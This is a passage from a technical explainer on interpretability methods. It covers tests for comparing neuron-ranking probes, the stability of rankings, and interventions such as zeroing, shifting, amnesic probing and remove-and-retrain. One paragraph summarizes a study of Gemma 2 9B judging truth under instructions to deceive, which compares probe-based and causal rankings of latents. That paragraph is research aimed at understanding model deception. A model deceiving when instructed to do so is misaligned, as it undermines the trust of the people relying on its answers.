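When sentences come in pairs, a permutation test is safer. It randomly swaps the two probes' results for whole pairs, recomputes the difference in accuracy, and repeats this many times to see how often chance produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

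Training sets in cross-validation overlap, so the results from different folds are not independent. Researchers often compare the folds' accuracies with a paired t-test or a Wilcoxon test, which assume independence. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated 420 scenarios in which two models had the same expected performance. At a 5% significance threshold, these tests gave false positives about 19% of the time with ten folds and 77% of the time with 30 repetitions of the cross-validation. Of 210 biomedical studies whose tests were described clearly enough to judge, 204 ignored the dependence between folds.

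Pooling the individual test cases from all folds is no better. On one dataset, it raised the false-positive rate from 24% to 38%. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging* likewise warns that a binomial test greatly overstates significance if it counts repeated tests of the same data as separate trials. Zeng and colleagues propose a test called SHARP, which changes the cross-validation to produce pairs of independent results. Researchers can use these pairs to estimate the correlation between folds, which ordinary cross-validation can't separate from the variance. A single untouched test set avoids the problem when there is enough data.

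The claim that a subset retains 95% of full accuracy needs a non-inferiority test. Finding no significant difference between the probes doesn't support the claim, because a small test set can hide a large difference. A non-inferiority test instead assumes that the subset falls short and checks whether the data contradict this. For each test sentence, let x be 1 if the top-k probe is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let y be the same for the full probe. The average of x − 0.95y over all the sentences is

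A(k) − 0.95 × A(full)

The subset passes if the lower limit, which is this average minus 1.645 standard errors, is above zero. For sentence pairs, the standard error is computed from the pair averages. In the middle row of the table, the average is 0.0285 and the standard error is 0.0098, so the lower limit is 0.012 and the subset passes. But if the claim is that the subset retains 95% of the gain over chance, the average drops to 0.0035 and the lower limit to −0.013, so the subset fails.

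Karwa and Singh's rule accepts a subset that only just crosses the 95% line. Such a subset has an average margin over that line close to zero, so it fails the non-inferiority test. Showing that a subset retains 95% usually takes a few more dimensions than reaching 95% once.

Testing many properties also requires a correction for multiple comparisons. With 27 independent comparisons (nine properties in three models) and a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. Holm's method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/27, the next with 0.05/26 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

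Researchers can test several values of k without correcting for multiple comparisons if they fix the order in advance, test from the largest k down, and stop at the first failure. A false claim then requires a false positive at the first tested k that truly falls short, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing upward from k = 1 until a value passes does not guarantee this limit.

### How much a ranking depends on the sample

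Even with clean splits, a new sample of sentences may give a different ranking. The usual measure of stability is the Jaccard overlap between the sets of dimensions selected from two samples, which is the number of dimensions in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Fan and colleagues use this ratio to compare ranking methods. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. For two sets of equal size, sharing half their members gives an overlap of only 0.33, and sharing 82% gives 0.7.

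Larger samples generally give more stable selections. Blicharz and Grunwald repeated their L1 selection 15 times for each of six text generators. Mean overlap rose steadily with sample size, reaching between 0.68 and 0.75 at 7,500 cases per run. They also note that a strong penalty on a small sample can select no neurons, which counts as perfect overlap.

*RACE* (2026) ranks the neurons of Qwen3 4B on growing sets of programming problems and compares each top 1% with the one selected using all 378 problems. In the feed-forward layers, the overlap rose from 0.58 with 10 problems to 0.92 with 300. This overstates the stability of the ranking, because those 300 problems are also in the full set. Comparing rankings from two samples with no shared problems would be a harder test.

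With only one sample, researchers can use the bootstrap, which draws new samples of the same size from it with replacement. Each bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original cases, so chance patterns in the original data tend to recur. In the noise example, the top 25 dimensions from two separate samples would share 0.8 dimensions on average, while those from two bootstrap samples of the same data would share about four. Researchers should therefore compare bootstrap overlap with the overlap from the same procedure after shuffling the labels, not with the overlap of random sets.

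A single average also does not show which dimensions are stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses bootstrap samples to assign a probability to each possible description of a neuron. The equivalent for a ranking is the share of resamples in which each dimension reaches the top k. These shares can show that a few dimensions are almost always in the top k, while many others reach it only in some resamples.

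A stable ranking can still be wrong. Sorting dimensions by index number always gives the same ranking, but that ranking carries no information about any property. Eswar and colleagues' comparison of rankings from 8 and 128 text samples in Llama 3.1 8B is a more realistic example. The rank correlation was 0.994 for the activation-based ranking and 0.9998 for the one that combines weights and activations, yet the model turned out to need the rows that each ranked as unimportant. The two tracing methods were much better but less stable, with correlations of 0.913 and 0.965.

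An unstable ranking can also be useful. In the toy table, dimensions 1 and 4 separate the classes equally well, so after standardizing, the ranking might put dimension 1 first in one sample and dimension 4 first in another. The Jaccard overlap between the two selections would be zero, although either dimension alone decodes the property perfectly.

### The hallucination neurons re-examined

In a September 2026 study, Cavus and colleagues re-examined the neurons that Gao and colleagues had linked to false answers, using Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. They took 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web questions). Each model answered every question ten times, and they kept only questions with ten right answers or none. This gives clean labels but makes detection easier than in practice, where many questions fall in between.

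An L1 probe then selected the neurons, and five diagnostics tested the selection. The table gives the results for Gemma, in the order TriviaQA, BioASQ, NQ-Open for the first three rows.

| Diagnostic | Warning sign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with unselected neurons | Above 0.7 for more than about 30% of selected neurons | 7 of 10, 8 of 8, 4 of 4 |
| Jaccard overlap across five bootstrap samples | Below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69, 0.45 |
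| Share of L1 selection also top-ranked under L2 | Below 50% | 10%, 25%, 0% |
| Setting selected neurons to zero | No more effect than random neurons | Accuracy down 2.4 points; random neurons, 1.4 (TriviaQA) |
| Jaccard overlap between datasets | Near zero | TriviaQA and BioASQ 0.29; TriviaQA and NQ-Open 0.08; BioASQ and NQ-Open 0 |

The first three results suggest that the L1 probe picks representatives from groups of similar neurons. Chance can't easily explain why 19 of 22 selected neurons have a close match elsewhere, because even with only 200 cases, the largest of some 350,000 chance correlations would be about 0.33. Two neurons that both respond to false answers will correlate for that reason alone, so it would be informative to compute the correlations separately for true and false answers. Whether or not the correlations remain, the selected neurons are not the only ones with the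 information.

Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. The overlaps are also coarse for the smallest selections, since two sets of four neurons can have a Jaccard overlap of 0.33 or 0.6 but nothing in between.

The intervention effects are small but statistically significant, with p < 0.001 for Gemma on TriviaQA and p = 0.026 for MedGemma on BioASQ, where accuracy fell by 0.9 points. However, these p-values come from comparing the altered model with the intact one, so they don't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones.

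The p-values may also be too small. A drop of 2.4 points is a net loss of 12 correct answers on the 500 test questions, and McNemar's test gives p < 0.001 for that only if no answer changed from wrong to right. The study probably pooled its five random seeds into 2,500 answers. If the seeds reused the same questions, those answers were not independent.

Comparing datasets gives the clearest evidence that a subset can predict well without being unique. The TriviaQA and BioASQ subsets share four neurons, far more than expected by chance, while the BioASQ and NQ-Open subsets share none. Yet the NQ-Open probe detected false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809, using the same weights.

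Across the six combinations of different datasets, the mean AUROC was 0.726, well above the 0.563 that Vaddi and Vaddi found between more varied domains. The similarity of the tasks probably helps, since all three datasets consist of open-ended factual questions. Cavus and colleagues regard their findings as refining the original claim rather than refuting it. A few neurons can detect false answers, but other small sets can too, and the probe's selection depends on the sample, the penalty and the questions.

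## Whether the model uses the top-ranked dimensions

A ranking can pass every check described so far even if the model uses none of the top-ranked dimensions. Suppose the next layer of the toy model uses dimension 1 and has zero weights on dimension 4. A probe on dimension 4 still labels every sentence correctly, but changing that dimension can't affect the model's output. Checks based on a newly trained probe can't detect this, because they use only the vectors and the labels. Two models with identical vectors at one layer but different later layers would produce identical results in every check.

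Only an intervention on the model itself can show whether it relies on the top-ranked dimensions, so cleaner data splits or a second type of probe don't help.

### How a probe can favour unused information

Some ways of fitting a probe make the problem worse. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. They describe the vectors by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another. The probe's weight on each of these directions is then

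w = c / (v + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the property, v its variance, n the number of examples and λ the strength of an L2 penalty. Even a direction unrelated to the property has a small covariance with it by chance. Without a penalty, dividing by a tiny variance turns this into a large weight.

For example, suppose n is 8,000 and the property has a standard deviation of 1. A direction with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.3 with the property gets a weight of 0.3. An unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of about 1.1. With λ = 10,000, these weights drop to 0.13 and 0.0001.

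Emneby, Yocum and Allen trained probes to read people's birth years from the vectors of Llama 2 7B. They then copied the component along the probe's direction from one person's vector into another's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted birth decade should move towards the first person's. With an unpenalized probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a penalized probe, the error fell to 7.1, although that probe fitted the birth years less closely.

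More data would not always solve the problem, because the same thing happened in a small transformer when the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Ranking dimensions by the weights of a lightly penalized probe could therefore give high ranks to dimensions that the model hardly uses.

### Comparing subsets inside the model

Interventions allow the same comparison of top, bottom and random subsets without a probe:

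1. Choose a layer and rank its dimensions using training sentences.
2. Run the model on a test sentence up to that layer, and change only the top k dimensions.
3. Run the remaining layers on the changed vector and record the output.
4. Repeat with the bottom k dimensions and with many random subsets of k dimensions.
5. Compare how often each subset changes the output, and how often it changes only the property in question.

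The simplest change is to set the dimensions to zero. Another is to shift them towards the mean of a different class:

new value = old value + α × (mean of target class − mean of current class)

In the toy table, shifting dimension 4 of plain sentence A with α = 1 raises it from 0.2 to 1.4, its value in the negated version. If the model uses this dimension for negation, its output should now fit the negated version. Zeroing the dimension doesn't lead to such a specific prediction.

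Antverg and Belinkov tried both on multilingual BERT in English, Spanish and French. They changed the vectors of all words that had a given attribute, then checked which words the model predicted. They counted all errors, and also counted separately the errors that kept the lemma but changed the attribute, such as "made" for "makes".

In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if", and after 600 to 700 dimensions were zeroed, it produced meaningless punctuation. Zeroing also did not distinguish good rankings from bad ones, and a reversed ranking sometimes did better than the original.

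Shifting dimensions changed the model's predictions far more than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions with the largest difference in means caused errors in 49% of predictions. In 37% of predictions, the gender changed but the word stayed the same. Zeroing the same dimensions caused errors in 1% of predictions and changed only the gender in 0%. As expected, shifting the top-ranked dimensions had the most effect, shifting random ones sometimes raised the error rate a little, and shifting the lowest-ranked ones had no effect.

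The table shows the share of predictions in which only the attribute changed, at the point where shifting more dimensions stopped helping. The number of shifted dimensions is in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe weights | Greedy Gaussian selection | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
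| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The difference in means has the highest share in five of the nine rows and never needs more dimensions than the other rankings, though it was usually the weakest of the three under probing. Greedy Gaussian selection, which had the best small subsets for probes, is usually the weakest here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the difference in means tends to select dimensions that the model uses.

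However, the intervention may favour this ranking. It moves each dimension in proportion to its difference in means, which the ranking also sorts by, so the top dimensions move furthest and the lowest-ranked ones hardly move. The lowest-ranked dimensions' lack of effect is therefore partly a result of how the intervention works. Using this ranking also caused more unrelated errors than using the other two, as one would expect from larger changes. A fairer test would also compare subsets after scaling the shifts so that the total change has the same length for each subset.

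### Neurons that detect false answers but don't control them

Shifting dimensions doesn't always work, even when a probe decodes the property well from them. Vankadaru and colleagues tested whether the neurons that detect false medical answers could also be used to correct them. They chose neurons and directions using training questions, then intervened in the layer where detection had been best, on a held-out fifth of the data.

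| Measure | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Change in output, random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

The interval for the difference includes zero, but it is also consistent with the selected neurons having more than twice the effect of random ones. Stronger interventions did not change how correct the answers were. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, the targeted intervention never differed significantly from its controls after correction for multiple tests.

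Some of these comparisons had little chance of finding an effect. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B gave only 89 false answers, so a fifth of the data would contain about 18. But there was no advantage on the datasets with many false answers either, so these neurons are poor targets for this kind of correction. Even so, the model may use the information. The signal is spread over hundreds of neurons, and Vankadaru and colleagues note that changing several layers or a whole subspace might still work.

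### Ranking by effect instead of information

Interventions can also produce a ranking. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address, and asked for one of the two. They ranked neurons, here single dimensions of an attention head's output, in two ways. The causal ranking orders neurons by how much zeroing each one lowers the log-probability of the right answer. The information ranking orders them by the mutual information between a neuron's value, sorted into one of eight bins, and the type of prompt (a network question or an ordinary one).

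| Model | Top neurons of the two rankings | AUROC of the top causal neuron | Mean AUROC of random neurons in the same head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | Same neuron | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Different heads | 1.000 | 0.680 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Same head, different neurons | 1.000 | 0.748 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Same head, different neurons | 0.969 | 0.675 |
| Qwen3 8B | Same head, different neurons | 0.665 | 0.633 |

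The causal and information rankings agree on the top neuron in only one model. In Qwen3 8B, the neuron with the largest effect detects network questions hardly better than a random neuron from the same head, although the head as a whole detects them perfectly. This comparison covers only the top neuron in each ranking, and two nearly equal neurons could easily swap places. Some disagreement is also unsurprising because the causal ranking concerns producing the answer, while the information ranking concerns recognizing the type of prompt. Still, the disagreement means that an information ranking can't be used in place of a causal one.

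Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied Gemma 2 9B as it judged statements true or false under instructions to deceive. They ranked a sparse autoencoder's latents once by alignment with a truth probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to each latent. The two top-200 lists shared 22 latents, compared with 2.4 expected by chance.

They then removed equal numbers of latents and counted how many answers flipped on held-out statements. Removing latents near the top of both lists flipped 12.2% of answers, removing those near the top of only the probe's list flipped 8.5%, and removing random ones flipped 1.0%. The gap between the first two figures is partly expected, because the second ranking selects for sensitivity. The probe's list is clearly better than random, so decodability is some evidence of use, but it is an unreliable guide to which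 latents matter most.

### Unnatural values

A common objection to setting a dimension to zero is that the dimension may never normally be zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model. Alternatives include the dimension's average, its value on another input, and a constant chosen to do the least damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that results depend on this choice and that researchers often leave it implicit.

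Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. Take two matched inputs from different classes, where a dimension has the value a in the input being changed and a′ in its partner, with midpoint m. Setting the dimension to v is then a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the value unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the classes, and −1 gives the dimension its partner's value.

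In the toy table, dimension 4 is 0.2 in plain sentence A and 1.4 in its negation, so m is 0.8. Zeroing the dimension gives the plain sentence a dose of 1.33, which makes it look even more plain, and the negated sentence a dose of −1.33, which goes beyond a full swap. For pair C, the doses are 2 and −2. Zeroing therefore doesn't remove the negation information from this dimension, and the strength of the intervention varies from pair to pair. Setting the dimension to its overall mean of 1.0 comes much closer to removing that information, with doses between −0.33 and 0.33.

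Shifts can also create unnatural vectors. Antverg and Belinkov used α = 8 for the top-ranked dimension. With the same α, a shift would raise dimension 4 of plain sentence A to 9.8, far above its values of 1.4 to 1.8 in the negated sentences.

Even values that are natural individually can be unnatural together, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the vectors of a class fill a circle of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of one point with the second coordinate of another can give a point r√2 from the centre, outside the circle. This deviation is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, but it may activate a pathway that natural inputs never use. The output could then change as predicted for the wrong reason. Testing several intervention strengths, including some within the natural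 range, shows whether an effect depends on extreme values.

Random controls are also essential because any large enough change damages a model. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, removes a property by deleting directions from the vectors instead of single dimensions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original experiments on BERT and compared the original removal method with mean projection, which uses class means to delete one direction per class. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

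| Property removed | Original method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependencies | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The drop from 94.1% to 8.7% is weak evidence that BERT uses syntactic dependencies, because the original method made 779 deletions and the same number of random deletions did even more damage. Mean projection needed only 41 deletions. Its drop was smaller but is better evidence, because 41 random deletions had almost no effect.

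### Redundancy and compensation

An intervention can also fail to detect that the model uses a component, because other components may compensate for its removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) describes a well-studied case in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, the model must predict "Mary". Three attention heads help produce this name, but removing all three lowers its lead over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

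Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each component's effect before and after removing the main set. Components whose effect grows are likely backups. This method identified the eight known heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard measure on the intact model. The same approach could test a ranking of dimensions. If zeroing the top k has little effect, researchers can keep them at zero and check whether changing other dimensions has a larger effect than before.

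Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation for apparent compensation. Many of the components that seem to compensate are already active in the intact model, where they counteract the main signal. When the main signal weakens, they counteract it less, so the output changes less than the removed component's contribution would suggest. In the GPT-2 example, seven of the ten heads they could test fit this explanation. Under either explanation, a small effect from removing a component can understate how much the model uses it.

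### Removing features and retraining

*Remove and retrain*, or ROAR, is an influential way to address the problem of unnatural inputs. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* to test rankings of an image's pixels. They replace the highest-ranked pixels with an average colour in both the training and test images, train a new model from scratch, and measure its accuracy. Accuracy should drop more with a good ranking than with a random one.

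Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in an image classifier's test images, and its accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new model trained on images altered the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

They also built a dataset with 16 features, four of them informative, and removed features in the worst possible order, uninformative ones first. Accuracy soon fell when the model wasn't retrained, which made this ranking look useful, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features were gone.

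However, because ROAR retrains the model, it measures what a new model can learn from the remaining features rather than whether the original model used the removed ones. Suppose the model in the toy example detects negation using only dimension 4. Zeroing that dimension without retraining would disrupt the model, showing that the model uses it. After retraining, the model would switch to dimension 1 and recover completely, showing that dimension 4 isn't necessary. Applied to a layer's dimensions, ROAR would resemble the deletion test described under bottom-k controls, with the retrained later layers in place of the probe.

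Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that removing the top-ranked features and retraining can make good rankings look bad, because the original model may rely on only some of the informative features and the retrained model can use the others. They prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain, which is the top-k check with a whole network as the probe.

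They also propose freezing the original model's hidden layers and retraining only its final classifier on the kept features. This stays closer to the original model and was about 100 times faster in their set-up. Speed matters because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, every point on a ROAR curve requires a full retraining.

A good ROAR score can mislead too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps that rank the pixels. Blurring can't add information about the model, but the scores still improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. They improved because blurring makes the removed pixels form solid patches. A model retrained on photographs of birds reached 71% accuracy with half the pixels removed at random, but 28% with one random rectangle of the same area removed.

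Dimensions of a vector have no spatial neighbours, so blurring doesn't apply, but near-duplicate dimensions could have a similar effect. If a ranking places whole groups of near-duplicates together, removing dimensions in that order would remove all copies of some information at once. The ranking could then score well even if the original model never used that information.
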